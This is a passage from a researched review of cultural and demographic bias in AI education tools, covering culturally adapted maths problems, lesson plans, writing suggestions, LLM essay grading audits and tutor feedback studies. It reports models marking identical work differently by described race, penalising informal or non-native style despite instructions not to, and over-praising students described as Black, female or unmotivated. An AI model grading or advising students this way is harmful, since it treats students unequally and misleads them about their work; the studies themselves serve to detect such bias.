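| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how someone from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Writing in the local language barely narrowed the gap between the model's answers and those of people in the country, or widened it. Mentioning where the student is from helps little more. Asking the model for a prediction worked best, closing about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4. No prompt could close the gap completely, because the model gives one answer and people in every country disagree with each other.

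The gains were largest where a country differs from the English-speaking world in well-known ways. All four models adjusted best on religion, and Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries where prompting helped most. The models did poorly on trust in institutions and the fairness of elections. Prompting also helped little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where only small adjustments were necessary. GPT-5.4 overstated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models have a coarse picture of each country, which shifts their answers in roughly the right direction. That fits the Finnish result, since a coarse adjustment makes answers worse when the default was already about right.

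The picture AI models give of a culture may also be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares the output of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other models for 40 countries with successive rounds of the World Values Survey. The models do well at placing societies but badly at following how their values have changed.

### Stories with local scenery

A model's coarse picture of a country can become a stereotype when the model has to write something, though it does limited damage in a multiple-choice survey. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for 50 "potential" stories for each of 236 countries, such as Norwegian or Ghanaian stories. The 11,800 stories used many national symbols, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine, but the plot was nearly always the same. Someone lives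 in or returns to a small town or village, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and organises a community event that puts things right.

In one story for Ghana, young people have forgotten their traditions because of smartphones, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Some of the Indian stories start with a character who wants to leave the village for an education, but many of these characters also come back. Rettberg and Wigers argue that the model portrays most countries from an outsider's perspective. It links fjords with tourism and the film *Frozen*, whereas a local newspaper would write about ferries, bridges and salmon farms.

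GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the prompt contained almost no detail. A teacher who supplied a plot would get different results. But a teacher who asks for "a story from Ghana" to make a reading lesson more inclusive is using much the same prompt, and any one of these stories would probably look fine because the sameness only shows when someone reads fifty of them.

### Word problems for other countries

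Even mathematics materials can reflect a particular culture, because the problems need people and things to count. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) examines GSM8K, a standard collection of school maths problems, and identifies 1,198 questions that could be adapted to another culture. Of these, 87% contain a person's name and 32% contain a currency sign. Most of the collection's settings are American.

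In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) tested how well LLMs adapt maths problems. They told Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a primary school maths teacher in a named country, translate a problem and fit it to the local culture. They used 60 problems and seven languages, with Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi for students in India, Sindhi and Urdu for Pakistan, and Sicilian and Italian for Italy. Then they traced what happened to 6,489 names, foods, places and other details.

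The models nearly always changed names and currencies, and usually changed foods. They did not adapt references to school structure, so they kept "third-graders" even though Pakistani students would be in Class 3. In Urdu and Sindhi, they turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-hunting competition at Eid, a Muslim festival that has no such custom. The three models made the same kind of change to a detail 62.5% of the time, but chose the same replacement only 33.5% of the time. Suchdev and Lovato point out that choosing different replacements is not a fault in itself, because Giulia and Chiara are equally good Italian substitutes for Sarah.

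The loss of variety is a bigger concern. Suchdev and Lovato measured it with entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of cases that have the value i. Eight equally common names give an entropy of 3 bits, and each bit lost halves the effective number of names. Entropy fell in all 21 combinations of model and language. Personal names lost 2.64 bits on average, which is like going from 60 equally common names to about 10. The prompt covers one problem at a time, so a model has no way of knowing that it has already used a name in the last one. A class that worked through the whole set would keep meeting the same few children.

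One of the best-known failures reported in the study may be correct usage. When writing for Bengali-speaking students in India, the models gave prices in "taka" in 77 of 101 cases. Suchdev and Lovato count this as a mix-up with Bangladesh, whose currency is the taka. But Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee "taka", and Indian banknotes carry the word in Bengali script. Neither of the two annotators knew Bengali, although they consulted colleagues about ambiguous cases. These audits are hard because auditors must know the culture well enough to recognise a mistake, and their own plausible errors are as easy to overlook as the model's.

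### Whose history, and whose idea of a lesson

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) examined complete lesson plans that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot produced in August 2024 for each of the 53 standards in the Massachusetts civics course for 13- and 14-year-olds. They based their prompts on what ten local history teachers said they would type, and got 310 plans with 2,230 activities. They checked each activity for specific content about the history or experiences of marginalised groups.

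They found none in 94% of activities. Most of the rest mentioned such groups without changing the main story, and only one activity went further. The plans on the Civil War and civil rights covered the constitutional amendments that ended slavery and extended rights to Black Americans, but left out activists such as Frederick Douglass and Martin Luther King.

The share with multicultural content is lower when counted by activity than by lesson, since many activities are short warm-ups or summaries. Education Week (2025) reports that 27% of Gemini's lessons and 23% of Copilot's had some multicultural content. Trust told the magazine that even these figures may be too high as a general guide, because the content appeared almost only where the Massachusetts standard was about diverse groups. Other states' standards often give these groups less attention.

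The chatbots' lessons also need to be compared with lessons that people write. Trust and colleagues cite research on civics materials that American teachers sell to each other online, which also featured flags and the Liberty Bell heavily and gave little attention to marginalised groups. The chatbots may simply have reproduced an existing norm. In *Whose Histories Will a GenAI Tool Generate?*, Maloy, Gattupalli and Trust (2025) found that more detailed prompts began to widen the content of ChatGPT's lessons on the Cold War space race, but they still advise teachers to add their own knowledge.

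Sometimes the problem is the viewpoint rather than an omission. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) worked with educators in Hawai'i on tools for checking AI-made materials. The paper includes an example of AI-generated text that glorifies Captain Cook's relationship with the islands and glosses over the harm he did.

AI lesson plans also reflect particular ways of teaching. In the Massachusetts study, 90% of activities required students only to remember, understand or apply something, and 45% required only remembering. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference. Rubel and Goidel, in *ChatGPT's pedagogical approach and the potential for hidden curriculum*, had ChatGPT write 45 lesson plans on probability, some for a "successful" school, some for a "struggling" one and some with no description. It favoured direct instruction, in which the teacher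 explains and the students follow, regardless of the description, or lack of one. Direct instruction can be a good way to teach probability, but it is one tradition among several, as is self-directed learning, and a busy teacher may adopt the chatbot's approach without noticing.

### Writing with AI suggestions

Students also encounter a tool's cultural orientation when they write with it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether that orientation affects what people write. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through an online platform and randomly assigned them to write with or without AI.

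Everyone wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about their favourite food, their favourite celebrity, and their favourite festival and how they celebrate it, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The topics follow the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's model of culture as an onion, with visible symbols on the outside and values at the core. In the AI groups, GPT-4o suggested an ending for the sentence whenever the writer paused for a tenth of a second. Writers could accept the suggestion with one key or keep typing. After accepting one, they had to type at least one character before the next appeared.

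Agarwal and colleagues measured drift towards Western style by comparing texts from four groups: Indians and Americans, each writing with and without AI. The texts written without AI show how the two nationalities naturally write. Indians who used AI wrote more like Americans than the other Indians did, which suggests that AI has a cultural pull. The change was partly in content, such as which foods they chose, and partly in manner, as they described their own food and festivals more as a Western visitor might. Both nationalities wrote more efficiently with AI, but the Americans gained more.

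Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey of AI users. But the experiment was small, with only 24 people in the group of Indians without AI, and the participants were adults doing paid tasks, not students writing essays. GPT-4o is also old by now, though the basic mechanism does not depend on one model. Someone who wants to write about the actor Shah Rukh Khan and sees "Sylvester Stallone" appear on the screen can save effort by accepting the suggestion. Autocomplete also usually gives writers no place to state a nationality or a preference, so they cannot use cultural prompting.

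LLMs' default writing style also has a cultural orientation. Delikoura and colleagues describe research that found ChatGPT's prose pompous and close to the norms of the dominant white group. Students who copy it may come to think that good English sounds like this.

### Does the teaching work equally well everywhere?

Most of the evidence is about whether a model can solve a problem, which is easier to test than whether it can teach. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) describes versions of 1,319 GSM8K problems for India, China, Japan, Korea and several African countries, with new names, places, foods, currencies and activities but the same numbers and logic. Suchdev and Lovato report that models generally did best on the American originals. Since the arithmetic is identical, the changed settings must explain the difference. A tutor that gets a problem wrong will probably also explain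 it wrongly.

Tests in other languages can hide this weakness if they only translate American problems. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) presents a method that also replaces names, organisations and currencies, such as changing dollars to shillings. According to Suchdev and Lovato, this method reveals performance gaps in less-resourced languages that translation alone does not.

An AI tutor can give a correct answer and still explain it poorly. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026), which tests AI tutors on Nepal's school curriculum, uses the term "contextual blindspot" for the tendency to explain universal ideas through things like baseball or American history. Students learn new ideas by connecting them to what they already know, so a student in Nepal who doesn't know baseball has to work out the game as well as the idea. To find out how much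 this matters, researchers would need to have one tutor teach the same lesson in several languages and settings and then measure what the students learned, because the tutor's accuracy in solving problems is only a rough substitute for measuring learning.

### Digital neocolonialism and the case for shared tools

In *Generative AI and Power Imbalances in Global Education*, Nyaaba and colleagues (2024) see a larger pattern they call digital neocolonialism, in which dominant countries or big technology companies use digital technology to control and exploit others, continuing the inequalities of colonial times. In education, this includes spreading one language and culture, controlling curriculum and content, and dominating the market. They give the earlier example of online courses and digital textbooks that institutions in rich countries made for learners in poorer ones.

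The argument does not depend on anyone intending harm. A ministry of education can read a foreign textbook before approving it, and the text will be the same next year. A chatbot writes something different for every student, its developer can change it at any time, and nobody in the country sees most of what it writes. Students and teachers accept suggestions that look right, and the country's writing becomes slightly less local. If developers then train on that writing, the next model has less local material to learn from. The money spent on these tools also goes abroad, and the same lesson costs more in languages that split into many tokens. *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026) calls one result epistemic injustice, because students' own cultural knowledge becomes marginal or invisible in their education.

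One argument for shared tools is that some students may otherwise have no help, and an American explanation of fractions is better than none. Khan Academy, an American non-profit, made its AI assistant free in Hindi for all teachers in India in 2024, and India's national council for school textbooks has used AI to translate books for the first two grades into 22 Indian languages, as Suchdev and Lovato note. Much of what students need, such as algebra and chemistry, is also the same everywhere, and many students want international English because universities and employers ask for it.

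Treating a country's average values as the right ones for its students is also a problem. A gay student in a country where most people condemn homosexuality may be better off with a chatbot that does not follow the majority. Wedgwood and colleagues likewise warn against treating a match with survey answers as a social ideal. Some people who worry about Western values assume that every learner in a country shares the views of its median citizen, which is also a stereotype.

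Building a model locally does not guarantee a better fit, either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, an Arabic-language model, on questions for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. When they asked it to predict local people's answers, its predictions were slightly further from those answers than the plain English baseline, while those of all four large general models were closer. Jais is much smaller than those models, so the result may reflect limited ability more than limited cultural knowledge. Still, a country that wants control over its AI tutors may have to accept weaker ones for a while.

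Much of the disagreement is about whether AI adds to local teaching or replaces it. The access argument is convincing for a student with no teacher or textbook in the subject. It is weaker where a school drops good local materials because the chatbot is cheaper. The neocolonialism argument is strongest on control, since no evidence here suggests that foreign companies will give local educators a say in the defaults unless someone makes them. Schools can regain some control by having teachers revise what the AI writes, which Suchdev and Lovato consider necessary. But in the schools that would gain most from free lesson materials, teachers often have the least time to check them.

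## Do automated graders mark some students' writing unfairly?

The best-known comparison of machine and human marks for different groups of students comes from ETS, the American organisation that runs the TOEFL English test. In 2024, ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o mark 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, aged about 13 to 18. Expert raters had already marked the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o used the same scoring guide, without sample essays, and neither the model nor the raters had information about the students' race.

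GPT-4o gave an average mark of 2.8, compared with the raters' 3.7, according to The Hechinger Report, an American news outlet that covers education. It marked white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 of a point lower than the raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (an average of 3.2, compared with 4.3). Johnson and Zhang considered the extra penalty for Asian American students too large to ignore, but they could not explain it.

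### Reluctance to give top marks

One possible reason is that GPT-4o awarded only three sixes, the top mark, while the human raters awarded 732. The human raters gave Asian Americans the highest marks of any group, so a grader that rarely gives sixes would lower their marks the most, even if it treated equally good essays alike.

Suppose GPT-4o's score rose by only two-thirds of a point for each extra point the human raters gave. Asian Americans averaged 0.6 of a point above the overall human average, so their average from GPT-4o would be 0.4 above its overall average of 2.8. That gives 3.2, which matches their actual average from GPT-4o, even though the same rule applies to every student.

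However, the two-thirds rule does not fit the other groups. One reader of the article calculated that GPT-4o's marks were 73% of the human marks for Black and Hispanic students and 77% for white students. All three groups lost about 0.9 of a point, so white students' human average must have been roughly half a point higher. Under the rule, they should have lost about 0.2 of a point more than the other two groups, but they did not. A grader that is harsh only near the top of the scale would fit better, but averages cannot confirm this.

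Newer models also squeeze marks towards the middle, which researchers call compression. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. All three models gave the weakest work higher marks than human markers did, and the strongest work lower marks. Averaging the models' marks did not solve the problem, because they shared the same error. GPT-5.4 still bunched its marks in the middle with the prompt that worked best for it, which explicitly instructed it not to.

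Corsi and colleagues studied accuracy rather than groups of students, but compressing scores toward the middle predictably lowers marks for a group with many excellent writers and raises them for a group with many weak writers.

General strictness is easier to fix than compression. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that LLMs trained to follow instructions tend to mark lower than people, mainly because they are stricter overall, not because they give too much weight to length. A school can correct this by adding the same amount to every mark. Undoing compression requires stretching the scale, which also magnifies the grader's random errors.

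Some older graders erred in the opposite direction. According to The Hechinger Report, a 2012 study found that e-Rater, ETS's earlier scoring program, tended to give TOEFL essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human raters did. Some of those students may have memorised well-organised paragraphs that a person would recognise as off-topic. An experimental 2021 grader built on BERT, a small language model, also gave Asian Americans higher marks than human raters did for answers about a reading passage. Results from one grader therefore don't reliably predict results from another, even for the same group of students.

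### Comparing writers within one band

Averages are less misleading when researchers compare only students whose writing human raters judged about equally good. Gayed (2026) did this in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, using 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with downloadable weights, on 480 other TOEFL essays and used it as the grader.

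The raters had placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', so even a perfectly fair grader would give the German speakers higher marks on average. Gayed therefore compared the model's average marks for speakers of different languages within each band. The model marked each essay in half-point steps, but the public data show only whether the raters placed an essay in the low, medium or high band, not their exact marks.

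In every band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish got higher marks than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

| | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of human marks | 1 to 2 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 4 to 5 |
| Model's average for European minus East Asian languages | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| German speakers' essays placed in the right band | 20% | 64% | 86% |
| Japanese speakers' essays placed in the right band | 64% | 92% | 52% |

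Overall accuracy would have hidden these gaps. The model chose the right band for 76.5% of the German speakers' essays and 79.1% of the Japanese speakers', so the Japanese speakers appear slightly better off. In fact, the model moved nearly half of their high-band essays down to medium, while it moved many of the Germans' medium-band essays up. (The figure of 20% for Germans in the low band comes from only 15 essays.)

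The mix of essays used for fine-tuning does not explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number of these essays (56 and 52), but the model marked Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed offers two explanations that the data cannot separate, only the second of which would be bias. The first is that the bands are wide. Essays that deserve a 4 and a 5 are both "high", so the European writers may have earned their higher marks by being mostly near the top of each band. The second is that the model reacts to sentence structure, organisation or typical errors that come from the writer's first language, in ways the TOEFL scoring guide does not intend.

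Gayed's own tables give the first explanation some support. The 11 languages fall in almost the same order whether they are ranked by their share of high-band essays or by how far the model marked their essays above or below the average for their band (the rank correlation is about 0.96). Hindi speakers are near the top of both lists, so the divide is not simply between Europe and Asia. However, a biased grader could produce a similar order. People whose first language is very different from English often find English harder, and their writing may also have more of the features that the model marks down.

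A rough calculation suggests that the width of the bands explains only part of the gaps. If the human marks in each regional group follow a bell curve that matches the published band shares, real differences in quality would create gaps of about 0.02 in the low band, 0.08 in the medium band and 0.15 in the high band. That accounts for half the actual gap in the high band but hardly any of it in the low band. Rater errors could account for some of the rest. In a group that writes well overall, an essay in the low band is more likely to be there because of a harsh rater, and an accurate machine would then mark it higher. Some bias seems likely, but its size is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need the raters' exact marks or would need to have some of the essays marked again.

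Gayed also describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu with a similar result. Their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more generous than the raters to all four language groups they tested, and most generous to German speakers. But the essays in both studies came from the same collection, so any oddity in how the raters marked German speakers would affect both results.

### When only the style changes

Another approach keeps the content of an answer the same and changes only its style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers in standard academic English, 20 each for mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essays. They rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar and spelling mistakes, once in informal language, and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal maths answer ends "then just divide by 2 and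 boom x = 4".

Two models, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English. They did so anyway on the essays, where the rewritten versions lost the following number of points on average:

| Change to the essay | LLaMA 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
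| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. LLaMA's penalty for informal language was consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so nearly every informal essay lost two points. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 penalties was significant, a loss of 0.40 for non-native phrasing in maths with Qwen. Style apparently influences a grader's judgement of how well an essay argues, which can't be checked as directly as an answer such as x = 4.

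The instruction may still have reduced the penalties, since Jadhav and colleagues did not run the test without it. They also wrote all the answers themselves, including only 20 essays, all fairly good. Slang can make an argument less precise, so some of the informal essays may really have been a little worse. Neither model is recent, and the study did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Developers can also build a grader so that style has little influence on the mark. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system based on GPT-5-series models. It marks short answers about what to do in difficult situations, such as a dispute between two friends leading a group project. An LLM checks each answer for specific features, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict. A separate formula, fitted to human ratings, then turns the results into a mark from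 1 to 5.

Walsh and Ivan added random typing errors to 545 answers. When they altered 30% of the characters, which makes a text barely legible, the average mark fell only from 3.11 to 2.98, but it fell to 2.24 when they altered 40%. Rewriting the answers in simpler or more complex English made little difference.

This result is encouraging, but Walsh and Ivan work for the company that developed the grader, and the answers averaged only 54 words. Random typing errors also differ from the regular patterns in the English of someone who grew up with another language, and about 80% of the students were native speakers or wrote like them. The test shows that a grader can ignore bad spelling, but not whether this one is equally fair to non-native speakers.

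General-purpose models with ordinary prompts still seem to give style more weight than people do. Corsi and colleagues measured features such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and writing errors in the psychology assignments. The marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated more strongly with these features than the human marks did. This could harm students who know their psychology but write plain or faulty English. Good prose and good ideas often go together, though, so the correlation does not prove that the models rewarded prose alone.

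### English language learners and an older scoring engine

The older scoring systems that LLMs are replacing are not neutral. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with PEG, a scoring engine whose first version dates from 1966. The current version of PEG combines more than 800 features of an essay's language with a model trained on past student essays. The three LLMs are the newest general-purpose models in any of these comparisons between groups of students.

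Third- and fourth-graders wrote the 541 essays, which were about national parks or crabs. About a third of the third-graders and nearly half of the fourth-graders were English language learners (ELLs). Huang and Wilson gave the LLMs the scoring guide and five marked examples, and told them to act as raters familiar with writing at this age. The table shows how closely the LLMs' marks agreed with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa.

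| | PEG | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLs | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Other students | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

PEG has the widest gap between the two groups, but it still agrees with the raters on ELLs' essays slightly better than any of the LLMs do. A school that chose the grader with the smallest gap would choose GPT-4o. Its ELLs' marks would be no more accurate than with PEG, and its other students' marks would be less accurate.

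Kappa also depends on how widely the marks in a group are spread, so Huang and Wilson ran further tests. PEG's errors were significantly larger for ELLs than for other students, while the LLMs' errors were not. When the researchers held the human mark constant, however, ELL status helped to predict the errors of all three LLMs but not those of PEG. It explained only about 1% to 1.6% of the variation in the LLMs' errors. As Huang and Wilson describe them, these tests measure the size of the errors but not their direction, so it is unclear whether ELLs' marks were too high or too low.

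### Guessing who wrote the essay

An automated grader can mark students differently depending on how the prompt describes them. Delikoura and colleagues summarise a study by Warr in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, changed its marks for identical writing when the prompt mentioned the student's race, social class or type of school. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) includes an example from May 2024 in which ChatGPT gave a third-grader's story 1 point out of 2 for spelling, grammar and punctuation when the prompt described the student as White, and 0 when it described the student as Black. The comments were also harsher when the student was described as Black. But this is only one pair of replies, so the difference may be due to chance.

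Teachers can avoid this problem by leaving out such details, but the writing itself may reveal them. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, tested whether GPT-4o can guess a writer's background and whether its marks are less fair when it guesses correctly. They used 5,592 essays from the collection ETS had used. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed each writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and marked the essay.

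GPT-4o predicted the writer's gender in only about 8% of cases, but was right in 92% of those. It predicted the writer's language background almost every time and was right in 82% of cases. Always predicting "native" would have been more accurate on five of the six essay topics, where more than 90% of the students were native speakers. GPT-4o did better than that only on the sixth topic, where a quarter of the students were non-native speakers.

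When GPT-4o correctly guessed a student's language background, its marks were about 0.21 of a point further from the human marks for non-native speakers than for native speakers, on a six-point scale. When it did not guess correctly, its marks were slightly closer to the human marks for non-native speakers. Gender made little difference whether or not the guess was correct.

The essays of students whom GPT-4o recognises as non-native speakers may simply be harder to mark accurately. GPT-4o presumably recognises these students by their English, so they are probably the ones who write least like native speakers. It marked the essays in a separate session, with no guess about the writer in the prompt, so the errors don't establish that it marks students unfairly because it recognises them as non-native speakers. Researchers could test for this by editing the telltale phrases out of some essays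 without changing their quality and seeing whether the errors shrink. The results also leave it unclear whether the errors raised or lowered these students' marks.

### Audits that found little or no bias

*Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) also tested GPT-4o, using about 5,200 essays by American middle and high school students. Burleigh and colleagues had kept these essays out of the public version of their data, so GPT-4o could not have seen the marks in its training text. Unlike the ETS researchers, they gave it a sample essay for each mark and told it how common each mark was. GPT-4o's average mark for each group of students was fairly close to the human graders' average, and Burleigh and colleagues judged its bias to be minimal.

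For Asian American and Pacific Islander students, the difference between GPT-4o's marks and the human marks was not statistically significant. In the ETS study, the same model had marked Asian Americans most harshly. The sample essays may have helped, but the two studies also graded different essays, so they do not show which change mattered. With the samples, GPT-4o still tended not to give top marks. It gave no sixes, although the prompt included an essay that had earned one.

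The audit found that GPT-4o's marks for Black students were 0.71 standard deviations below its marks for Asian American and Pacific Islander students. Human raters' marks had a similar gap, so the gap is not evidence that GPT-4o added bias.

Whether a difference counts as "minimal" also depends on the threshold researchers choose. Burleigh and colleagues counted a difference as important in practice only if it reached 0.5 standard deviations, while Whitmer and Beiting give 0.15 as the benchmark for possible machine bias. Burleigh and colleagues describe all the differences between human and machine averages as small or negligible, but by the usual convention "small" starts at about 0.2, which is above Whitmer and Beiting's benchmark.

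Burleigh and colleagues acknowledge that compression, the bunching of marks in a narrow range, is another problem for this kind of audit. A grader that gave every essay a 3 would show no gap between groups, but its marks would be worthless. Good writers, including those from disadvantaged groups, would lose marks they had earned.

In *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, Baldwin (2025) used a maths test instead of essays. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose which of two students with the same total score should win an award for the test. Only first names, such as Susan or Latoya, hinted at the students' race, and Baldwin swapped the names and the answers to balance out everything else. GPT-3.5 picked the student with the typically Black name in 66.5% of the cases where it made a choice. GPT-4 did so in 51.3%, which is not statistically different from half.

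GPT-4 may still have been biased, despite the finding of "no detectable bias". It made a choice in only 567 of 2,000 cases, so a true rate from about 47% to 55% would fit the result. Its refusal to choose in the other cases was arguably right, since the students had tied. Choosing a prize winner is also quite different from marking an essay. The study is more useful as a warning that one model's bias may be absent from its successor, and that bias does not always disadvantage the group one would expect.

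Two other tests compared essay marks directly. In a study by Yancey and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4's marks for short essays showed no significant bias by gender or first language. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested graders trained for a French exam used for purposes such as immigration to Canada or French citizenship. The graders showed no bias by gender, language or type of task on the main set of essays. Small biases by language and task appeared only among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly.

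### Are human marks a fair yardstick?

Most of these studies treat the human mark as correct, although human raters often disagree. Corsi and colleagues cite research on UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between two markers of the same compulsory course ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. At the University of Cambridge, the strongest of the three LLMs had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks, which is within that range. At the other two universities, the models' correlations were near the bottom of the range or below it.

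Random disagreement between raters largely cancels out when researchers compare the averages of big groups. If raters share a tendency to mark one group too harshly, that error stays in the averages, and a grader that marked the group correctly would look biased in its favour. The ETS result and the experiment with four mixes of training answers both have this weakness. If the ETS raters had been slightly too generous to Asian Americans, some of GPT-4o's extra penalty would be a correction. Nothing suggests that they were, but the comparison cannot rule it out.

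Some evidence suggests that human marks are less dependable for certain students or kinds of writing. In Huang and Wilson's study, a second rater marked 57 of the essays, and the two raters disagreed significantly more about the development of ideas in ELLs' essays than in other students' essays. This could be chance, since there were so few essays and six aspects of writing to compare, but it is plausible that people, too, find ideas harder to judge when the English is faulty. Length may also sway human raters. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports a correlation of 0.71 between human marks and word count in one large collection of American essays. Some of this correlation is deserved, because long essays often contain more good material.

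The raters whose marks Burleigh and colleagues used had received anti-bias training but still gave Black students lower marks on average than Asian American and Pacific Islander students. Burleigh and colleagues point out that this gap may reflect unequal schooling rather than unfair marking. If so, a fair grader should reproduce the gap, and a grader that removed it would hide the problem from the schools that need to address it.

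A school cannot assume that an automated grader will be reliable on questions where its teachers agree. Hardy combined 890 results from eight studies in which models ranging from BERT to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini marked short answers to the same ten questions. The questions on which people agreed most were not the ones that the models marked best. On the question with the highest human agreement, students had to name a character's traits, but LLMs often accepted a passing action or emotion instead, such as caring for a sister.

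Published results may also make automated graders look better than they are. Hardy found 75 studies that had tested language models on these ten questions, and 65 of them did not report the standard measure of agreement for every question. Studies that report only an overall figure, or only the easier questions, give little help in identifying which students a grader serves badly.

The style experiment by Jadhav and colleagues has an advantage here because it doesn't rely on human marks. It measures the penalty by comparing a machine's marks for two versions of the same answer. But a school also needs to know whether its teachers would do any better. A teacher who tries to ignore slang may still take off a point for it. Jadhav and colleagues set one human score for each question rather than for each version, so their results cannot show whether a person with the same instruction would have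 been fairer.

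## Do AI tutors and feedback tools treat students differently?

AI tutors and feedback tools mostly produce text, and differences in wording are harder to measure than differences in marks. If one student reads "great start!" and another reads "this claim needs evidence", someone has to decide whether the difference matters and which student is better off. To measure such differences, researchers have counted words, compared reading levels and had an LLM score whole conversations. Most of these audits keep the student's work the same and change only the description of the student.

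### Twelve descriptions of the same writer

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Stanford researchers Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and the other half argued that a hill on Mars that looks like a face is natural. The researchers told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on excerpts to help the student revise.

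They then repeated the request 12 times for every essay, each time adding one sentence that described the student as Black, Hispanic, Asian, White, female, male, motivated, unmotivated, above or below the class's academic standards, an English language learner (ELL), or having a learning disability. Including the plain request, this produced 31,200 sets of comments.

To find out what changed, Tan and colleagues compared how often each word appeared under two descriptions. They compared the comments for Black, Hispanic and Asian students with those for White students, and the comments for female students with those for male students. For ELLs and students with a learning disability, the comparison was with the plain request. The measure for each word is

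log-odds ratio = log(odds of the word in feedback A / odds of the word in feedback B),

where the odds are the number of times the word appears divided by the number of all other words. If a word makes up 2% of feedback A and 1% of feedback B, the ratio is about 0.7. Tan and colleagues adjusted the estimates for rare words, divided each ratio by its standard error, and kept the words whose difference was statistically significant. They removed words about the essay topics and listed the 20 most distinctive words that were significant for more than one LLM.

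The table lists some of these words. Its last column shows the approximate share of the feedback that the 20 distinctive words made up, with the plain request and with the description.

| Student described as | More common | Less common | Share of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELL | spelling, vocabulary, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Having a learning disability | try, great, let's, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, vague | 3.3% → 6.6% |
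| Black | excellent, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, polished | evidence, claim, reasoning | 1.7% → 3.7% |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic, polished | evidence, vague, confusing | 2.4% → 3.9% |
| Female | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, data, contradict | 6.1% → 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | structure, nuanced, academic | 5.8% → 10.1% |

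Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled generally got more praise and less criticism than their counterparts. One comment for a Black student began "Your personal story is powerful!", while White students were more often told to avoid the first person and add evidence. Students described as high-achieving got suggestions for developing their ideas, and those described as low-achieving got short corrections.

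The words that distinguish feedback to English language learners are about correct English and include hardly any praise, although the paper's abstract groups these students with those who are over-praised. Like the other groups, they receive fewer comments on evidence and reasoning.

Some of the increase in the last column was inevitable, because Tan and colleagues picked the words for being unusually common in the same feedback. The sizes of the increases are still informative. Calling a student an ELL or unmotivated had a large effect, while calling a student female had little. Mentioning race at all had some effect, since the words typical of feedback for Black students also became about a third more common when the prompt called the student White.

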